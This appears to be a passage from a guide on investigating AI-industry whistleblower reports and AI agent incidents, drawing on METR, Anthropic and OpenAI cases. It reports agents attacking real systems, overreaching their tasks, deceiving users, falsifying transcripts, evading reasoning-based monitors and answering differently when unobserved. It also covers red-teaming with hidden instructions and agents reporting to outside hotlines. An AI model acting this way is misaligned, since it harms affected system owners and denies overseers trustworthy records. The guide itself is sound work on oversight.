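| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | A public report, with a private one for each company | Approval of non-public evidence, but no editorial control |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | A full report | Removal of non-public information, with a redaction statement |
| Monitoring pilot, October 2026 | A broad summary | Removal of sensitive information, which METR couldn't independently disclose |

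The first row comes from *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which says METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR describes the companies' power as choosing which non-public evidence it could disclose. That seems a good model for most agreements because it lets the developer protect secrets but not soften conclusions.

An investigator negotiating access should settle the redaction statement before starting work, while walking away is still easy. A useful one might read:

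> The developer asked us to remove nine passages. We agreed that seven contained trade secrets or security details, and we have marked them. Our agreement required us to remove the other two, although we thought readers should see them. One of the two is evidence for our second finding.

### Legal review

A lawyer should read the letters to the developer before they go out, and the whole report before publication. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A leading developer or its chief executive would probably count as a public figure. A manager unknown outside the company may have to prove only carelessness.

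English law is harder on publishers, which matters to anyone writing about Google DeepMind's staff in London. The publisher usually has to prove that the statement was true, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Courts consider whether the publisher asked for the other side's account, so offering a proper right of reply also helps the publisher defend a lawsuit.

The lawyer should check each sentence against the evidence for it. "The developer didn't run the test" and "the developer lied about the test" need different evidence, because lying requires knowing that the statement is false. A carefully defined finding of reasonable cause won't help much if the headline states the accusation as fact. Attributing the accusation to a source doesn't remove the legal risk, since someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally responsible for it too.

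Truth is no defence to a breach of confidentiality, so an investigator who has signed a secrecy agreement can break it by publishing accurate information. Even without an agreement, an investigator may face a trade-secret claim for publishing a document that they knew the source had a duty to keep secret. Describing the relevant part is often safer than reproducing it.

Small organisations should also check their insurance before they publish. AIWI notes that one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 lost its coverage.

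### What readers need in order to judge a report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Who paid | Fees, grants, free services, and any ties to the developer or its competitors |
| Access and limits | Which records and people the investigator saw, and which requests failed |
| Method | How the investigator chose the records and witnesses, and which work AI tools did |
| Standard of proof | Its definition, in a sentence |
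| Findings | One allegation at a time, with the evidence for and against it |
| The developer's answer | When the investigator asked, what the developer replied, and what changed as a result |
| Omissions | Questions outside the scope, redactions, and who requested them |

Readers also need to know which facts the investigator checked and which the developer supplied. METR, for example, studied a period beginning on 26 June because, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the company's package store that day. METR attributes this claim to OpenAI and says that confirming it was out of scope. Without this attribution, readers would have assumed that METR had checked the date.

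### The WilmerHale review

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the company rehired him within five days. Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, which relays an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the departing directors demanded an independent inquiry into his conduct. On 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

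In March 2024, OpenAI published the committee's summary, about 400 words long, with its announcement that Altman would rejoin the board. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors. It found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address its concerns.

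The summary is fairly informative about the process, but it doesn't explain what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recalled the old board's claim that Altman had lacked candour with it. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons, which is a finding about what the directors believed. The summary doesn't reveal whether WilmerHale thought they were right.

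Mint reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent directors memos based on about 70 pages of Slack messages and HR documents. The memos accused Altman of, among other things, deceiving people about internal safety protocols. Yet WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Both could be true if the directors objected to the alleged deception and not to any particular danger. But outsiders can't check how WilmerHale treated the memos because, according to Mint, the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings and no written report ever appeared.

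Boards have some good reasons to keep such reviews private. Witnesses may be more open with a lawyer who won't quote them, and publication can weaken the legal privilege that protects the lawyer's advice. But here the client wrote the only public account of an inquiry into its own chief executive. The committee could have asked WilmerHale at the start for a version it could publish.

The board also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024. Two years later, the House Oversight Committee (2026) was concerned that Altman might be using OpenAI to raise the value of companies in which he had a stake. The committee asked him for a briefing on how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest, and for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee that reviews them. A fuller public account in 2024 might have answered some of the committee's questions.

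### The OpenAI Files

Two nonprofit watchdogs, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025. Its readers can see far more of the evidence than WilmerHale's readers could, but they get less help weighing it. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the report draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The allegations include restrictive exit agreements, broken safety commitments and conflicts of interest among the directors overseeing OpenAI's restructuring. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the information had already appeared in the media.

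A report based on public material leaves the developer nothing to redact, has fewer confidential sources to protect, and lets readers look up the originals. But one that cites 200 sources may rely on fewer independent witnesses, because several articles may draw on the same former executive.

The two nonprofits said they had received no funding or editorial direction from Elon Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other OpenAI competitor, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. This was prudent, since OpenAI later subpoenaed its critics and said it was looking for such ties.

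Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told The Verge that the work was archival and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But in the press release, Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project said the research showed Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Publishers can't really leave readers to draw their own conclusions if they also announce conclusions to the press.

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and didn't respond to Nolan. A reporter's request for comment on a finished report is no substitute for a right of reply, because it comes too late to correct the text.

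### Corrections

A report should give a contact address for corrections, and the investigator should answer the developer's complaints as seriously as anyone else's. Every substantive change needs a date and a note of the old wording, and earlier versions should stay available. For example, someone who saw only the later version of the wiki timeline wouldn't know that an earlier version called the "employee" addresses "OpenAI-related".

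If a mistake undermines a finding, the investigator should withdraw the finding at the top of the report and tell the people who received or cited it. Admitting smaller mistakes can make a report more believable. For example, METR explains in a footnote that its investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

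### What followed AIWI's anonymous disclosures

AIWI lists what the story "led to" for each of the 16 anonymous cases in its database. The entries include policy changes, official inquiries, resignations and much press coverage. Some of these events would probably have happened without the disclosure.

| Disclosure | What came later | Did the disclosure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's policy allowed "sensual" chats with children | Meta confirmed the document and revised it | Almost certainly |
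| The same | 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry opened | Probably in part |
| xAI's safety teams had warned managers about child sexual abuse material | French police raided xAI's offices days later | Doubtful |
| xAI employees described disorder behind Grok's antisemitic posts | Turkey blocked Grok, and X's chief executive resigned | Probably not |
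| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth model was failing internally | Meta hired a new AI chief and laid off about 600 people | Probably not |

The evidence is strongest for Meta's policy because the company changed the document that the source disclosed. The official inquiries seem connected too, but the attorneys general wrote to several companies, so they evidently had wider concerns about chatbots and children.

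AIWI's account of the French raid doesn't show that the disclosure caused it. The story appeared on 2 February 2026, and AIWI writes that criminal investigations "expanded" afterwards, so they already existed. Police also rarely plan a raid in a few days. AIWI credits an earlier disclosure, from September 2025, with triggering the investigations in France and Malaysia. That is possible, but a public scandal in December over Grok's deepfakes could have triggered them on its own.

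Grok's antisemitic posts were public as well, so a government didn't need a source inside xAI to object to them. In the Llama case, the disclosure and the later events may share a cause. If the model was failing, Meta had a reason to hire a new AI chief whether or not anybody told the press.

A direct citation, such as the footnote to Reuters in Alabama's subpoena, is much better evidence than timing that a disclosure prompted an official response. Without a citation, an investigator can check whether the response began before the disclosure, whether the officials could have learned the same fact elsewhere, and whether they acted on the specific information disclosed.

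Meta's policy is the only one of the 16 cases in which AIWI lists a developer clearly changing what the source had complained about. For OpenAI's shortened safety testing, for example, AIWI lists METR's corroboration, a changed debate and scrutiny from Congress, but no return to longer tests. Developers may have made other changes quietly, since announcing one could look like an admission. An investigator can write to the developer again six months after publication and ask what it has changed.

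## Disclosures about competitors and about the developer's own models

Developers sometimes receive disclosures about a competitor or about one of their own models. In both cases the developer has a stake in the outcome, so someone outside the company should usually investigate.

### A new employee with a story about a former employer

Engineers often move between AI developers and remember what they saw at their previous employer. Suppose an engineer joins developer B from developer A and mentions in a planning meeting that A released a model without running the cyberattack test it had promised. The engineer may be trying to warn someone, or may only be explaining why B should plan its own tests better. Similar disclosures can come up in job interviews or come from a contractor who tests models for both companies.

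Suppose someone who left developer A for developer B tells B that A skipped a test. If the story is true, B could win A's customers and recruit its staff, so B's managers would be tempted to believe weak evidence or pass the story to a reporter. If B has skipped tests too, they might prefer that nobody looks into it. B also can't see A's records, and if it asks A about the test, A can identify the source by checking who recently left for B.

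Under US federal law, B could also be liable for acquiring or using a trade secret if it had reason to know that someone broke a duty of secrecy to pass it on. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber in 2017 over files that an engineer had downloaded before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million. The fact that a test didn't run may not be much of a secret, but an explanation of why it mattered could easily include how capable A's model was or what A plans to release next.

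An engineer who tells a new boss about a former employer's conduct has little protection. The former employer could sue the engineer over trade secrets, because the federal immunity for whistleblowers doesn't cover disclosures to a new employer.

B should therefore learn as little as possible while making sure that the report reaches someone who can use it:

1. **Stop the flow of detail.** The person who hears the story can say: "Thank you for raising this. Please don't tell me any more or send me anything. We'll help you find a lawyer who works for you and not for us."
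2. **Write a minimal note.** It should give the date, who was present, and the fact that a new employee began to describe a possible safety problem at a former employer. It shouldn't repeat the problem.
3. **Keep it from research staff.** This includes B's safety researchers, although they are the obvious people to ask whether the story is plausible. If a researcher has already heard a technical detail, B's lawyer should decide whether that person can keep working on anything related.
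4. **Isolate any files.** Nobody at B should open, forward or delete them. B's outside lawyer can take custody and agree with the engineer's lawyer on what happens next.
5. **Get separate lawyers.** B's lawyer protects B, and may have to advise it to distance itself from the engineer. B can pay for the engineer's lawyer, but shouldn't direct the advice or receive a copy of it.
6. **Pass on the source, not the story.** The engineer's lawyer can approach an attorney general, the EU's AI Office or a neutral nonprofit. B shouldn't write the report or edit it.

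B could use this procedure to suppress a warning while appearing to act properly. B can reduce the risk by setting a date, perhaps two weeks later, on which the engineer's lawyer confirms that the engineer has had advice and knows where to report. The lawyer doesn't need to tell B what the engineer decided.

An immediate danger calls for faster action. If the engineer knows of an unfixed flaw that attackers could use to steal A's model weights, the engineer's lawyer should contact A's security team or a government cybersecurity agency that day. B still doesn't need to know how the flaw works.

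### Evaluators who work with several rivals

Nonprofit evaluators understand the technology and don't sell competing models, but the best-qualified ones already work with the companies that a source might accuse, so they may not be neutral. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Developers worry that an evaluator's staff will carry secrets from one company to the next. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the premises, as CNA reports. These precautions make it harder to take files away, but researchers can still remember ideas they came across.

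METR separates projects internally and restricts what staff may say about developers. Under the policy described in METR (2026), staff may comment on a company only on the basis of public information. They can point out that a published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but should avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task", because listeners might infer what METR had seen in private. METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge about.

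These rules make sense for protecting secrets, but they limit what a shared evaluator can do with a disclosure about a competitor. Suppose the engineer takes the story about A to an evaluator that has worked inside A. The evaluator may remember a document that confirms or refutes the story, but its agreement with A may forbid it to use that document outside the original work. If it takes the case and finds nothing, the engineer may reasonably wonder whether it was protecting its access to A. The evaluator should therefore tell sources which developers it has agreements with before it hears any details, and refer a source elsewhere if the accused company is among those developers.

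Working with several rivals at once also affects what an evaluator publishes. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the participating companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also let any company withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another developer withdrew because it disliked the findings it expected. METR disclosed all this itself, and the four companies might not have joined on stricter terms.

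Funding can also create a conflict of interest. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The restriction on employees matters because many of them are rich and own shares in their employer. If an Anthropic employee gave METR a large sum shortly before METR criticised OpenAI, OpenAI could question the criticism even if the donation hadn't influenced it. METR can afford to refuse these donations. According to its *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

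Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it doesn't accept other grants or investments from those companies. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating it.

Apollo's fixed-fee model could support more evaluators, since few nonprofits can raise $71 million. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes for the next contract, so METR's rule seems better for an investigator who may have to assess one developer using information from a competitor's employee. METR still depends somewhat on the companies it assesses, because they give it large amounts of free model access.

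### The Huawei Pangu case

A dispute in July 2025 shows how hard it is to judge an accusation about a competitor's technology, even when both models are public. The research group HonestAGI analysed Pangu Pro MoE, which the Chinese company Huawei had just released. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the model's parameters and those of Qwen-2.5 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Correlations between similar models usually don't exceed 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, which summarises the case from Chinese-language sources.

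Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, but acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice. Someone who claimed to work at Huawei then published an anonymous account on GitHub. According to this account, a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken competitors' trained weights, first from Qwen 2.5 and then from DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as its own work. The person also wrote that another team, with less freedom and worse access to computing power, had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

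HonestAGI measured how widely certain weights vary within each layer of a model, which produces a profile from the first layer to the last. The figure of 0.927 is a measure of how closely the two models' profiles rise and fall together, where 1 means perfectly in step. It doesn't mean that 92.7 per cent of the weights were the same. The test is based on the idea that further training changes individual weights but leaves much of the profile intact.

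Two models can have similar profiles for other reasons. For example, many models of this type may share a general trend from early to late layers. If that trend accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in each profile, the two profiles will have a correlation of about 0.9 even if the rest of the variation is unrelated. The usual ceiling of 0.7 is evidence against this explanation, but only if it comes from models with a similar size, design and number of layers.

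The number of comparisons the researchers made also matters. If 2 per cent of unrelated pairs score above 0.9, the chance of at least one such score when comparing a new model with 30 unrelated models is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. A high score against a model chosen in advance is therefore much better evidence than the highest of 30 scores.

A low score wouldn't have cleared Huawei, because someone who wants to hide copied weights can alter them. The similarity test is a good reason to look further, but it can't establish how Huawei made the model, who knew, or whether anyone broke a licence. Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under terms that let others build on it if they give credit, so any wrongdoing would mainly have been hiding the model's origin.

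| Claim in the anonymous account | Basis | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The Small Model Lab started from Qwen's weights | Stated as fact by an unidentified writer | The earliest saved versions of Pangu, and the logs of its first days of training |
| The team trained on "dirty data" to remove traces of Qwen | The writer "heard from colleagues" | Records of what data the team used, and when |
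| The lab also reused DeepSeek-V3 | Stated as fact by the same writer | A comparison with DeepSeek's public weights |

Early versions of the model would probably settle the first claim, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights and can barely form a sentence, while one that starts from Qwen is competent from the start. Huawei has those versions but doesn't seem to have published them.

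The account and the similarity test aren't fully independent, because the writer refers to methods for detecting a model's lineage and so had probably read about the test. The writer also clearly sympathises with the team that trained from scratch. That sympathy could have led them to tell the truth despite the risk, or to exaggerate a rival team's misconduct. The public evidence supports a serious suspicion of copying but doesn't prove it.

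Alibaba would have been the wrong investigator, since it had the most to gain from proving the claim. But it knows things about Qwen that outsiders don't, including any hidden marks it placed in the model. A neutral investigator could have asked Alibaba narrow questions about Qwen without showing it any of Huawei's internal information.

### What to preserve when the report is about a model

When a source reports that the developer's own model deceived someone, broke out of its limits or differs from its public description, an investigator may be able to rerun the event. This is an advantage over investigating people, but it only works if the developer has kept everything needed for the rerun.

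| What to preserve | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | A later version with the same public name may behave differently |
| All prompts, including hidden instructions | They show what the model was told to do, and which limits it was given |
| The tools it could use, and the network settings | A model can only break a limit that actually existed |
| Full transcripts, including written reasoning | An extract can hide what led up to the event |
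| Monitoring alerts, including those that staff dismissed | They show what the developer could have known, and when |
| Drafts of the public description, with the test results behind them | They can show whether a false description was a mistake |

Four incidents at Anthropic show why prompts and network settings belong on the list. In each, a Claude model attacked real computer systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic states that all four prompts included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Someone who had only a record of the model's actions would have seen it attacking strangers' systems, but would not have known that the statement about internet access was false.

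Overly strict preservation can also hinder an investigation. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack, so not even its own researchers could query it. This protects the model from misuse, but it also stops investigators from rerunning it. A better arrangement would let a few named people run it in isolation.

The investigator should check transcripts against logs that the model couldn't write to, such as network traffic recorded on another machine. Agents in the same hack falsified some of their transcripts. The investigator should ask for these logs and apply the usual custody rules to both the logs and the transcripts.

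The absence of an alert is weak evidence that no incident occurred. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. The monitors that rely on the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst one, because that reasoning led them to classify the systems under attack as simulated.

### When the responsible team holds the records

The team that trained or tested the model usually controls the evidence and understands it best, but it also has the most to lose from the investigation. The developer can have the security or infrastructure team copy the records on the first day and appoint someone who doesn't report to the responsible managers to lead the investigation. The responsible team should answer questions and explain its tools, but shouldn't choose which transcripts count as relevant.

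Even an honest team can leave out important evidence. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling records to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation improved the evidence before METR read any of it.

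Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2 per cent) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The second search was large, but it could find only what the first scan was designed to detect. Transcripts of a model deceiving its users without using the internet might never have reached the review. Checking a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts wouldn't help much with something so rare. If an investigator read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1 per cent, or more than 400,000 transcripts. It would be more useful to plant realistic fake incidents of different kinds and count how many the search finds.

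### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face hack, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. Under the plan, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log every incident in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and the worst would get a full investigation.

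The investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed over time, whether they deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking whether a particular training run rewarded this behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause or only this instance of the behaviour.

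The question about the fix is probably the most valuable to the public. If an agent cheated because training had rewarded cheating, blocking the website it used won't stop it from cheating elsewhere.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, after a narrower one to establish basic facts.

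Developers can fairly object to this because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, and retraining a large model for one experiment could be very expensive. Investigators could run some of the experiments on smaller models, but those might behave differently. Even with full access, investigators may not find a cause. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the bias in its Mythos 5 model's reasoning and couldn't identify a single source, though it found that more alignment training reduced the problem.

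Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents is fairly close to the proposal. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. By comparison, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators six days on site. But the proposal seems to let the developer decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate. A developer could instead let an outside body choose them from the full log.

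### The 44 incidents

METR had evidence that the hack wasn't an isolated incident. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection).

| Where the incidents came from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
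| Anthropic's published reports on three models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. By July, however, agents at OpenAI were falsifying their transcripts, so that conclusion was no longer reassuring.

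The list can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. Nearly half the incidents come from Anthropic's reports, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes. METR's own 18 incidents are the ones it found most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 successful cheats. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to help grade severity, although 7 of the incidents involved that model. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list stronger evidence that agents misbehave unprompted.

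METR warned that there could be much worse incidents that companies hadn't reported or hadn't noticed. Anthropic's fourth incident confirmed that some incidents had gone unnoticed. It happened in January 2026, before METR began collecting, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

### Reports from AI systems

An agent working inside a developer may be the only witness to what another agent did. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of letting AI systems report misconduct, notes that research agents can read file systems and Slack messages, and that AI monitors read the logs of both people and other AIs. The essay describes a hypothetical agent that sends its evidence to the company's internal channel without telling the user. It isn't clear that current systems can do this well, but the essay argues that developers could probably train them to. An earlier paper, *Infrastructure for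 AI Agents* (2025), proposed reporting systems for both agents and people.

None of the agents in the Hugging Face hack seems to have alerted a human. In September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* reported on two new hotlines where agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the hack, opened the AI Contact Hotline that month. Greenblatt asks humans not to use it. The hotline publishes encryption keys so that an agent can write a message only Greenblatt can read. The same keys appear on Greenblatt's GitHub profile so that the agent can check them. If the two copies differ, the agent should trust neither.

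### Why a model's account is only a lead

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The later tests are a good example for anyone checking an AI system's account. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and edited the evidence it saw. When the signs of a real network became clearer, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the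 model had been during the attack.

Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A model's account can therefore depend on the expected reader, and a message to an outside hotline may be less frank than a private answer to the developer.

An investigator should treat a message from an agent as they would the engineer's first report about a missing test. If the message alleges that another agent deleted evaluation logs on 3 September, the investigator needs the developer's name, the time and the system involved. They should then look for a record that neither agent could have changed, such as a backup made the night before.

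If 500 copies of a model read the same misleading file, their reports together are little stronger evidence than a report from one copy, just as colleagues who repeat one person's story add little to it.

Another AI isn't a reliable check on the account either, since METR's AI readers accepted the agents' claims too readily in the Hugging Face hack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to think those tools would sabotage the work, but thinks this probably won't hold for future models.

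### Confidentiality and false reports

Encryption does little to hide an agent from its own developer, because the agent has to write the message before encrypting it, and the developer can normally read everything the agent writes. Even if a hotline promises not to reveal which agent wrote to it, the developer may already know.

Nobody has settled what would count as retaliation against a model that reports to an outside hotline. A developer that dislikes such reports could train its next model not to send them, and might describe this as fixing a security problem. That description would have some merit, because an agent sending internal records to a stranger looks exactly like a data leak. Some agents also work in test environments that are supposed to be sealed, so a message from one of them to an outside hotline would be evidence of an escape.

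The law is also unclear. The federal trade-secret immunity protects "an individual", and an AI system is presumably not one. If an agent working for a hospital sends patient records to a hotline, the hospital, the developer or the hotline's operator could be liable. Until courts or legislatures decide, the operator would be wise to ask agents for a short description and no documents.

False reports could overwhelm a hotline even if agents judge most runs correctly. Suppose misconduct occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs, and agents report 80 per cent of it but also wrongly report 1 in every 1,000 runs without misconduct. Ten million runs would produce about 80 true reports and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 report in 100 would be true. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever misconduct is much rarer than false reports.

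People can also deliberately cause false reports. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email and chat accounts. They impersonated people, used social engineering and hid instructions in material the agents would read. A company could use the same methods to make a rival's agent accuse its own developer, and a person posing as an AI could write to the hotline. Greenblatt's keys let an agent check that it has reached the right hotline, but Greenblatt can't use them to tell who sent a message.

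An internal channel avoids some of these problems, since the developer can check which agent wrote the report and nothing confidential has to leave the company. But the report may go to the team whose model it concerns. A developer could send a copy of every agent's report to an embedded assessor, who could match it against the logs. Neither the developer nor the assessor should accuse a user the agent names until a person has checked the records, because the user may not know that the agent has complained.
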